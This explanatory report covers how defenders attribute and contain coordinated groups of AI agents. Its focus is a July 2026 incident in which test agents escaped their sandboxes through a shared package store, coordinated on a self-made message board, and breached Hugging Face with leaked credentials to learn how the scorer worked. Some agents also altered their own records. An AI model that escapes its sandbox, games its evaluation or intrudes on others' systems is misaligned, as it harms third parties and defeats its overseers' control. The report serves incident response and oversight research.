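# Attributing and Containing Coordinated Action by Many AI Agents

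## Why groups of AI agents are hard to trace and stop

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to take actions. For example, it reads a web page, picks a next step, sends a request or runs a command, reads the result and continues. One person can start hundreds of agents at once, and they may appear as separate accounts, machines and streams of requests rather than as a group. When such a group does damage, somebody has to work out where it came from, which security practitioners call attribution. Somebody also has to stop it from doing more, which they call containment. Both problems are much older than AI. Agents make them harder in some respects and leave them unchanged in others, and much of the difficulty depends on who holds which records.

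### An everyday example

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. Although the agent has no harmful purpose, the case has most of the parts of a serious intrusion.

Suppose the owner of a bicycle parts shop sets up an agent to check rivals' prices every night. The owner is the *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys the agent. The shop pays a *model provider*, a company that runs the language model and logs customers' calls to it. The program that runs the agent's loop and fetches the pages sits on small machines that the shop rents by the hour from an *infrastructure provider*, a term that also covers companies that supply storage, networks, domain names or code hosting. The shop has forty rivals, so the owner runs forty copies of the agent, each on its own machine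 with its own task and context (the text the model works from). Each running copy is an *instance*.

Every instance runs in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach outside it. These instances can reach only the web, the model and one shared spreadsheet. The spreadsheet lists the pages to check, and the instances write the prices back into it. This makes it the group's *command channel*, the route for instructions and results. An instance opens the spreadsheet with a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Model calls use another credential, the key to the shop's account with the model provider, and are billed to that account.

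One night a rival redesigns its website, and the instance assigned to it cannot find the price of a pedal. It writes a request for help in the spreadsheet. The other thirty-nine instances read the request and repeatedly try to find the price too. Without anyone intending harm, their attempts have taken the rival's site down by three in the morning.

### Who can see what

The rival now has a log full of requests from forty addresses, but the information needed to explain them is split among three parties.

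| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Actions on its own systems, network addresses, accounts active there | Which model was behind the actions, who ran the model, whose account paid |
| Infrastructure provider | Machines, traffic, the customer who rents them | The model calls behind the traffic, and often whether the customer or an intruder controls the machine |
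| Model provider | Model calls, the text going in and out, the account that made them | What the agent then did, and on whose systems |

The model provider's record is the richest of these. In the set-up that Chocron and colleagues assume, it holds the input, output, time, session and account for every call. It does not cover the operator's tools and machines, or anything the operator does to a text before the model receives it. Chocron and colleagues formally model two sides, the model provider and an authority acting for the victim. The infrastructure provider is a third, and in practice it is often the first party a victim can find, because a network address leads to whoever supplies the machine.

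In principle, the rival's technician could close the gaps by asking around. She could write to the infrastructure provider, which could look up its customer, who could check the spreadsheet. But a network address carries no information about the model, so she does not know which model provider to contact, or whether one was involved. Even if she guesses right, her report ("hundreds of requests for the pedal page at 02:14") gives the provider no efficient way to find one session among the huge number running at that minute. A group of agents is even harder to trace. If the shop had rented its forty machines from ten companies, each company would have seen a small customer fetching some web pages.

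Human intruders leave the same gap, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge, and investigators do bridge it with platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they argue that every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents can produce incidents faster than people can investigate them. They compare this with software vulnerabilities, where the US standards institute NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. The NIST figures count software flaws, not attribution requests, so this is only an analogy, but the mechanism is plausible.

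### Two separate questions

Tracing the activity means finding who or what is behind it, and stopping it means finding what someone must cut off. The two are easily confused, and the price monitor shows why they should be kept separate.

If the technician puts the price pages behind a login at ten past three, the requests fail and the site recovers, but she still doesn't know who sent them. If instead every request carried the shop's name and a contact address, as well-behaved web crawlers' requests do, she would know within a minute who is responsible. But the site would stay down because she couldn't reach the owner, who is asleep with the phone off.

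Even with the owner awake, the outcome depends on what gets shut off. If the technician blocks the forty addresses, the shop's software may rent forty new machines. If the infrastructure provider closes the shop's account, the instances lose their machines, but the spreadsheet and the model key survive, and the group can start again elsewhere. Revoking the model key stops every instance at once, unless there is a second key. Containment therefore has to address the group's ability to rebuild as well as its current activity. The login page did not meet that standard, because it protected only one site while the instances kept running and could move on to another.

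Attribution still helps with stopping agents, because it provides more ways to intervene. A victim acting alone can only block access to its own systems. A model provider that has found the right account can warn the operator, slow the agent down or suspend it. If the operator is careless rather than hostile, contacting them may be enough to get the agent stopped.

### The July 2026 case

The best-documented example began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into software. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software packages from a store they all shared inside OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's August technical report, from July 8 agents used the store to pass messages to one another and exploited a previously unknown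 flaw in it to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the number of communicating agents at roughly 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack that followed.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used credentials that other people had left exposed online and exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. They did this to score well on the test. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the solutions, but METR, which had the agents' transcripts, concluded that they were mainly looking for information on how the automated scorer worked.

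Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion, removed it from their systems and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI's staff, who were following up an alert of their own, linked the intrusion to OpenAI's tests when the same credentials turned up in both companies' investigations. They began shutting the tests down that day, and OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

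Hugging Face was able to contain an intrusion by AI agents without knowing which model they ran on. By the time of its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It could not say whether the agents ran on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so it had no way of knowing which model provider to call. OpenAI's own disclosure (2026) confirms that containment at Hugging Face was already under way when the two companies' security teams connected.

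In late June, an alert about network scanning at OpenAI led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board. Although the responders had found the source, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent activity in the store continued for another week, until the store became unavailable. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

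Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions by the agents. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed these actions by retrieving logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base and matching those logs to the company's own. The machine ran a test application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and required no login. Anyone who traced the traffic back to that machine would have found a customer whose only part in the attack was leaving the application open.

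In one respect this was an easy case, because OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider. No customer stood between the model logs and the people responsible for the agents, and nobody needed a court order to read the logs. Even so, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, is more optimistic and describes the activity as fully traceable through public records. But it was published in late November, when both companies' long accounts had been public for months, so it is encouraging for reconstructing events afterwards but little evidence that a group can be traced while it is still at work.

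### What agents change and what they leave alone

The most obvious change is that attacks happen faster. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and it assesses with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign. It also reports that the AI made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. A year later the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source framework for running attack agents. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that some intrusions using ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that the people behind them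 needed little technical skill.

Raw pace can mislead, though. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered span about four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. A fast typist could match that average for an hour, but not for four and a half days without sleep. The true rate was surely higher, since the count includes only the actions investigators could recover.

The number of agents also makes these groups harder to trace and stop. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes an attack framework with 44 agents, and the July group was many times larger. A human crew of 700 would have to be recruited, paid and managed, and someone in it would probably leak information.

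For containment, the most important difference between AI agents and a human team is probably that agents are easier to replace. Losing a member or a server sets a human team back, but an operator who loses an instance can easily start another with the same model and instructions. If the command channel has survived, the new instance can also read the group's notes. Hugging Face described its intruder as a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with a command channel that kept moving between public services. An investigator who follows one address may find that the machine behind it no longer exists, and a defender who removes instances one at a time may never catch up.

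Much else about tracing and stopping attacks stays the same. Chocron and colleagues argue that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, because they act through the same accounts and networks and leave the same kinds of traces. Google's threat analysts find that intrusions still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws the same conclusion from the July case, and OpenAI itself writes that groups of agents do not fundamentally change how intrusions work. For now, agents may even be easier to spot than a careful human. Google's analysts say that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave telltale traces in traffic and code, though they expect that to change as the models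 improve.

Agents also need a model, which human intruders don't, and somebody has to run it. If a model provider runs it, the provider probably has a log linking the calls to an account, though the account may belong to another victim. Help Net Security describes a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours, before somebody revoked the credentials. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, no provider log exists, and investigators have only what the victim and the infrastructure providers recorded.

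## When many agents count as acting together

Before anyone can trace or shut down a group of agents, they have to establish that the agents are acting together. Forty IP addresses overloading one website may belong to forty agents working from a shared spreadsheet, or to forty strangers who installed the same shopping assistant, and the website's logs could look much the same in either case. Closing the spreadsheet would disrupt the agents that rely on it, but the strangers' agents have no shared channel that anyone could close.

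### Coordination, correlation and common cause

*Coordination* means that what one agent does depends on information or instructions from another agent or from a director they share. *Correlation* means that agents do the same thing without any contact, usually because they are copies of one model facing the same problem. *Common cause* means that a single outside event or fault changes what many agents do at once. A statistician would call a shared model a common cause too, but separating the two is useful because an engineer can repair a faulty service, while behavior that comes from the model recurs in every new copy.

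In the bicycle shop example, thirty-nine instances went after the pedal page because one instance asked for help in the spreadsheet, so they were coordinating. If all forty had run into the redesigned page separately and kept reloading it, that would have been correlation. If the rival's server had malfunctioned and told every visiting program to retry at once, the flood would have had a common cause.

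A rough test is whether an agent would have acted the same way if the others had not been running. Shared instructions count as coordination only if they take the rest of the group into account. Otherwise any two agents with the same operator would be coordinating, since every operator instructs its agents. The shop owner who gives each instance a different rival is coordinating them by dividing up the work, even if the instances never communicate. A software company that ships one assistant with the same instructions to forty customers is not coordinating the forty copies, although its instructions shape what they all do.

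Contact can also happen without messages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and write. They cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms, which were not language models, had no explicit way to communicate, so an investigator would find no secret messages. But each algorithm reacted to the prices its competitors posted, which are information from other agents, so this counts as coordination.

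Influence alone isn't enough for coordination, though. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to an energy supplier when it cuts its price, then all leave when the surge in demand pushes the price back up. Under the rough test, this would count as coordination, since each agent's second move depends on what the others did. But the agents all read the same supplier's price and learned nothing from one another. It seems better to treat this as correlation with a feedback loop, since otherwise drivers stuck in a traffic jam would also count as coordinating.

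### All three in one incident

The July 2026 incident contains examples of coordination, correlation and common cause. We can tell them apart because METR could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, many with impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the flaw the agent must use. Agents with impossible tasks tended to look for a way to cheat. Many ended up probing the same package store before they had heard from any other agent, so at that point their actions were only correlated.

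Agents invented the message board more than once. Some were already using one by 17:00 UTC on July 8. About five hours later, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 and didn't know about the first board started another, which became the main one. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. A similar design is therefore poor evidence that the founders of two boards were in touch.

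Personal mailboxes have a more mixed history, because agents both invented them independently and copied them from each other. One agent made a mailbox on the evening of July 9, and no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a different agent made its own, apparently without having seen the first. Later that day, another agent inspected a mailbox seven minutes after its creation, wrote in its reasoning that it would use this new convention, and made one for itself. A list of mailbox names would not have shown which ones were copied.

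At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. To Hugging Face, this could easily have looked like an agreed withdrawal. METR thinks some external process killed them, because so many stopped together and it saw no earlier discussion of a shared deadline. If so, the agents stopped together because of a common cause rather than an agreement.

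Coordination is clearest where one agent changed course because of another. An agent with access to stolen email credentials considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, and did not send the email after another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. Other agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Some set up scripts that, after they submitted their answers, would report how the scorer worked. By then these agents would no longer be running and could not read the results. It is hard to explain this as many copies having the same idea in isolation, since the experiment is useful only if someone else reads the results.

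### What METR could and could not see

Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They could question researchers and ask for data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or access the internal model behind about 95% of the agents.

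They worked from two datasets. One was a copy of the main message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of larger files, and together the entries made up over 70,000 messages and files. The other dataset was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

Any claim about group size depends heavily on how OpenAI chose the transcripts. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will overrepresent attackers, and OpenAI later worked out that it covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for the board's address instead and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable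 author of six more, which is good evidence that few of the board's participants are missing from this set.

METR's figures of roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack come from this material. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent confirming that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Because the agents had different tasks, contact between them explains their sudden move to a single target much better than coincidence does.

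The main weakness is that AI did most of the reading. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. They spot-checked the results but admit that they had to defer substantially to these tools. They also found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they worry that this may have made the activity look more coordinated than it was. This is a serious concern when judging whether the agents acted together. The message count is fairly reliable, but the figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI classifier, and the descriptions of teams and leaders depend on AI summaries.

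The records also have smaller gaps. Some agents used other channels, many transcripts are missing a little activity, and some agents had altered parts of their own records. The investigators also had to estimate when each action happened. In a test on well-documented stretches, their median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. An error of that size could make an agent that copied an idea look like its inventor.

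### A group without a single leader

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent went on to send hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. The share was closer to 20% on July 9 and about 5% by July 11.

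Its influence was wider than those percentages suggest, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be between about a sixth and nearly a half.

Still, this agent was not the main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents took on that role, and the AI analysis identified eleven as the most important. Even those eleven seem to have directed only part of the activity. METR used its tools to examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons for joining. The investigators did not check this analysis carefully, but it suggests that most of the agents joined after reading about a promising line of attack.

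The agents also developed rules for sharing things. They marked files with an owner, posted HOLD to ask others to wait, and posted VETO to block a proposal. In one case an owner went silent and its file disappeared from the store. A teammate with a backup looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the backup. The rules did not always work, but the agents were still coordinating. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead, and another found that someone had overwritten a shared repository despite its HOLD.

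The mass stoppage on July 12 removed all eleven coordinators, and activity fell sharply. It also removed many ordinary agents, so the fall doesn't show whether losing the coordinators alone would have made the group collapse. By July 13 a different agent was coordinating much of what remained, so the surviving agents could evidently find a new coordinator within about a day. That morning, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents also began to sign messages cryptographically so that the rest could check who had issued a HOLD or a VETO. At least 19 agents had published keys for this purpose by the end of the day.

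### Who runs the agents and who directs them

The operator of a group of agents does not always direct it. The bicycle shop both operates and directs its agents, as did the human group behind the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed. OpenAI operated all the July agents but did not direct their joint activity. It had intended to keep them isolated from one another, and they organised themselves.

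Agents with different operators are a harder problem. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. There, no single party can switch off the whole group, and each operator sees only its own agents.

Such a group can still have one director. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in content that other agents would read. Suppose a hundred agents with a hundred different owners obey the same post. The owners don't know one another, and the agents may never exchange messages. The agents are still coordinating if the post's author gives them a joint task, such as overloading one website at noon, because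 the author is directing them as a group. If the author only tells each agent to reveal its own password, they are separate victims of one attack, and common cause is the better description.

Investigators can also mistake one participant for many. In a *Sybil attack*, a single party poses as many independent ones, for example by registering the same agent under dozens of names. Sixty of the Moltbook attempts were duplicate posts from one actor. An investigator who attributed each post to a different conspirator would search for communication among sixty participants when there was only one.

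### How much a coincidence proves

METR had transcripts, so it could often see one agent read a message and act on it. A victim normally has only its own logs and has to infer from similarities in the agents' activity that they were in contact. The standard tool for this is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

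Take an invented case. Agents break into two unrelated companies, and in both places they leave behind a file called "moth_ledger". Suppose that agents in contact with each other would share such a name 50% of the time, and that unconnected agents would do so 0.5% of the time. Then

likelihood ratio = 0.50 / 0.005 = 100.

If the investigators initially put the chance of contact at 1% (odds of 1 to 99), the shared name would raise the odds to 100 to 99, slightly better than even.

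Now suppose the agents are copies of one model, and that this model picks "moth_ledger" 25% of the time whenever it needs a name for that kind of file. The ratio becomes

0.50 / 0.25 = 2,

and the same investigators should move from 1% to only about 2%. The file name is just as strange to a human reader as before, but it has become almost worthless as evidence of contact.

The July board had a real clue of this kind, the letters "zz" at the start of agents' messages. The standard tool for reading the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put a message at the top, and METR believes the agents adopted it for that reason. Although "zz" looks like an arbitrary sign of membership, another copy of the model with the same tool and the same need might well start using it without ever seeing the board.

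If investigators know which model was involved, they can measure the 25% by running fresh copies of it in isolation on similar tasks and counting how often the name appears. If they don't know the model, as Hugging Face did not in July, they can only try a range of values and check whether the conclusion still holds.

Additional coincidences strengthen the case for coordination less than they seem to. Ten independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. But clues that come from the same model's habits are not independent. Once one match has shown that both agents run on that model, the other nine are largely to be expected.

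The most useful clues are things a copy could not have come up with alone, such as a long random string that one agent generated and another later used. Investigators still have to rule out a public source, because two agents that hold the same leaked password may each have found it on the same web page.

Shared business partners raise the same problem. Suppose two AI companies hire the same firm to test their models, and within a few weeks each reports that an agent got out of its test and reached a real system. The shared firm is a good reason to investigate, and an obvious suspicion is that one fault caused both escapes, such as a badly configured test environment that the firm used for both companies. But sharing a firm is not evidence that the agents communicated. To show that, investigators would need to find somewhere that one agent could write and the other could read, and then show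 that the second agent read something there before it changed its behaviour.

### Lessons from coordinated social media accounts

Researchers who study influence campaigns on social media have worked on a similar problem for years. They rarely see the instructions behind a campaign, so they look for accounts that resemble one another in ways unrelated users seldom do. They typically record which links, images, hashtags and phrases each account posts and when, then compare every pair of accounts. Rare items get more weight than popular ones, because thousands of people share the day's biggest news story, but few post the same misspelt slogan within ten seconds of each other. The researchers connect pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then examine the resulting clusters.

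The method depends on knowing how often unrelated accounts match by chance. Because it compares every pair, a small change in that rate can add or remove many false connections. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs, so if unrelated accounts match on some feature 0.5% of the time, there will be about 2,500 false connections. Requiring a match on a second, independent feature with the same rate cuts these to about a dozen. If the accounts belong to agents built on one model and match 25% of the time, there will be about 125,000 false connections, and a second feature may remove few of them because the same habits produce both matches.

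Using different models reduces the problem but may not remove it. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who tested over 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from test questions and doesn't apply directly to social media posts, but it suggests that shared errors are weak evidence of coordination between AI systems. Timing is also weaker evidence for agents than for people, because independent agents that monitor the same feed could reply to a news alert within the same two seconds every day, which would look suspicious in people.

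The opposite mistake is to miss agents that coordinate without resembling one another. A director can tell every account to use a different style and schedule. Reid and colleagues also report experiments by Buscemi and colleagues in which agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, developed the kind of faint signalling that hidden collusion would require. A detector that checks only for similarity could therefore flag a thousand innocent users of one popular assistant and miss a coordinated group of twenty that takes care to vary its behavior.

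Agents that avoid repeating one another's work may be a more revealing sign. Isolated copies of a model can't know what the others have tried, so they tend to make the same attempts, whereas a group can divide the work. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents often specialised in particular "lanes", and coordinators assigned other agents to lanes. If the bicycle shop's rival sees forty addresses all request the pedal page, they could belong to forty strangers using the same assistant, but if each address fetches a different fortieth of the catalogue, with no gaps or overlaps, they almost certainly have a common plan.

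## Linking scattered activity to a common source

If forty addresses each fetch a different fortieth of a rival's catalogue, the rival's technician can be fairly sure that the requests are coordinated, but she doesn't yet know by whom. *Attribution* means establishing, with a stated confidence, which source produced an observed action. It usually has four levels: the technician groups the requests that belong together, traces each group to a machine or account, finds out who operates it, and tries to work out what that operator wanted.

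Doubt builds up because each step depends on the one before. If she is 90% sure of each of the four steps, given that the earlier ones are right, she is only about 66% sure of the whole chain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Two older models

The security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan described a similar progression for human intruders in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015). Their tactical layer covers how the intrusion worked technically, the operational layer covers the shape of the campaign and the profile of the attacker, and the strategic layer covers who is responsible and why. They argue that attribution is a matter of degree, and that how much certainty an investigator needs depends on what is at stake. A government that wants to impose sanctions needs far more certainty than a technician who wants to block an address for an hour.

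The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013, treats every event in an intrusion as an adversary using some capability, over some infrastructure, against a victim. These four elements are the corners of the diamond. An analyst who knows one corner uses it to look for the others, which practitioners call pivoting. For example, a piece of malware may contain the address of the server it reports to, and that server's traffic may reveal other victims. The analyst also gives each entry its own level of confidence, so that a firm fact about a server doesn't make a guess about its owner seem more certain than it is.

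AI agents complicate the adversary corner. It already separates the person who carries out an intrusion from the party that benefits, since a hacker may work for a client. OpenAI operated the agents that carried out the July 2026 intrusion, but had not asked for it and gained nothing from it. An analyst would need separate entries for the instance, the AI model and the operator, and might be confident about only one of them.

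### Grouping the actions

At the lowest level, investigators look for actions that share a session, a tool, a file or a distinctive command. The best evidence is dependence, where one action uses something that only an earlier action could have produced. For example, if an intruder reads a newly generated key and someone uses it elsewhere five minutes later, the two actions are almost certainly linked, unless the key was made public in between.

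The simpler kinds of evidence are weaker when agents run in short-lived sandboxes, because each new instance starts a new session. Similar commands also provide little evidence of a common source if the agents are copies of one model. Failed attempts make the activity harder to link. In July, most of the agents' actions achieved nothing, and the ones that mattered were a small part of the record.

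Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (July 27, 2026), is the most detailed public reconstruction of this kind. The investigators matched Hugging Face's logs, including those from the machines that process uploaded datasets, with logs they recovered from the agents' outside base while stopping the intrusion.

The two sets of logs were hard to join. According to the timeline's summary, which Schneier on Security reproduces, the outside machine had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. Results came back through Hugging Face's public interface and through datasets used as *dead drops*, places where one party leaves material for another to collect. Investigators therefore had to match commands in the recovered logs with their effects in Hugging Face's logs. The agents had also encrypted payloads and split them into pieces, but the investigators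 deciphered most of them.

The replay page that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* puts the exact total at 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. That is fewer than three actions per cluster, so a cluster here is something like a single small step, and the number of clusters is no guide to the number of agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

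| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 |
| July 10 | 1,135 |
| July 11 | 7,677 |
| July 12 | 3,892 |
| July 13 | 1,130 |

These figures partly reflect which logs survived, so a quiet day in the table may have been busier than it looks.

Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout its summary to "the agent", while METR, which had the agents' transcripts, counted about 700 attackers. Both descriptions can be reasonable given what each organization could see. Hugging Face, the victim, could establish that the actions formed one campaign, but it had no good way to tell whether they came from one busy agent or from hundreds that shared tools and a base.

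The threat-intelligence firm behind SC Media's *Dead drops in public* had automatically catalogued two public repositories that the agents used as dead drops. It retrieved 510 of their 544 objects, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads cover only about eight and a half hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign, but they stop at 01:38 UTC on July 12, within minutes of when METR estimates that many of the agents stopped at once. The match is a partial check on that estimate because the firm's timestamps did not come from OpenAI, although the uploads could have stopped for some other reason.

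### Why hosted models refused the analysis

Hugging Face judged it impractical to reconstruct that many actions by hand, so it used AI agents to analyze the full log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts had also helped flag the intrusion.

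The investigators first tried leading commercial models. Their requests were full of real intrusion commands and malicious code, because a model has to read an attack to analyse it. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating a break-in from committing one. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and says they refused a large part of the work, which implies that they did some of it.

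Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also meant it did not have to send anyone else the logs, which contained live credentials. The company advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run themselves before an incident, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

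Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) goes further and calls effective defence impossible without the switch. That seems too strong. The refusals delayed the log analysis, but Hugging Face could have closed the vulnerable path and replaced its credentials without a complete timeline. It would, however, have known less about which credentials to replace.

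Because the reconstruction relied on AI, parts of it may be inaccurate, as with METR's analysis. But Hugging Face could check a claim about what a command did against a server log that no AI had written.

### From a cluster to a machine or account

Once investigators have a group of actions, they look for the machine that sent them or the account that authorised them. Network addresses, login records and rental records usually identify it, often correctly. But intruders often work through other people's machines and accounts, so finding the的 source may not identify the intruder. The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis has a category for infrastructure that belongs to an intermediary, which the victim is likely to mistake for the adversary's own.

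The July agents made heavy use of accounts and infrastructure that belonged to other people. Their outside base was an application belonging to a customer of Modal. On July 10 one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the credentials with the other agents. From July 9 to 13 the agents also stored data, credentials and attack tools in an account on a platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. That account belonged to another person whose credential had leaked. An investigator who traced the activity only as far as the account owners could have wrongly suspected as many as sixteen of them.

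People can trace activity to the correct machine and still name the wrong party. When Modal's part became public on July 28, some readers thought the agents had broken into Modal's own platform. Forlini reports that Hugging Face amended its timeline the next day to clarify that they had not.

To avoid wrongly blaming an account's owner, investigators can check whether the owner was using the account from a usual device during the suspicious activity, and whether the credential had leaked. Examining suspicious accounts together also helps. If fourteen accounts show suspicious activity in the same week and all their credentials appear in one public file, it is much more likely that someone used the file than that fourteen strangers conspired.

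### How the two investigations met

To identify the operator behind an account, investigators need a record that connects a name to the activity. This may be payment details or an internal address revealed by a carelessly written program. If a model provider ran the model, investigators may be able to use its logs to find the account that made the calls, perhaps with the help of a *canary*, a recognisable signal placed in content that the agent reads. Most of these methods fail when the operator uses stolen accounts or buys access from a reseller that knows little about its customers. In July, attribution was also harder because the operator did not know that its agents had attacked anyone.

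OpenAI's staff saw Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure and wrote to Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under July 16.) Neither company had yet connected the intrusion to OpenAI's tests.

On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts associated with its internal package store. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but initially saw no connection with Hugging Face. They later found that an earlier ExploitGym run had involved a file stored publicly on Organization 1's platform. They analysed the file and identified the account on that platform that the agents had been using as a *staging account*, an outside account that stores tools, data or credentials during an intrusion.

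OpenAI's responders preserved the account's contents, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident, and that its investigators had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI concluded that day that the two investigations probably concerned the same events.

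OpenAI discovered the link while making a routine request for Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. According to Willison's account, which draws on a talk by OpenAI, the company realised what had happened only when it learned that the credentials no longer worked. The companies' first exchange had not revealed the link, although it concerned the same intrusion. If they had compared staging accounts and hostnames on July 17, they might have found it three days sooner, provided that Hugging Face had already uncovered those clues.

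Incidents with the same operator are not necessarily connected. In May, other OpenAI agents used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. They shared an operator, a target and a source of access with the July agents. But the May activity happened during unrelated research, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion.

### How much the matches prove

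The staging account, the two credentials and the hostname all matched on July 20. Bayesian updating, the method behind the likelihood ratios in the "moth_ledger" example, can be used to work out how strong the three matches are as combined evidence. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that, before Hugging Face replied, OpenAI's investigators saw a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that both companies were looking at the same intrusion, and a 95% chance that Hugging Face had a different intruder.

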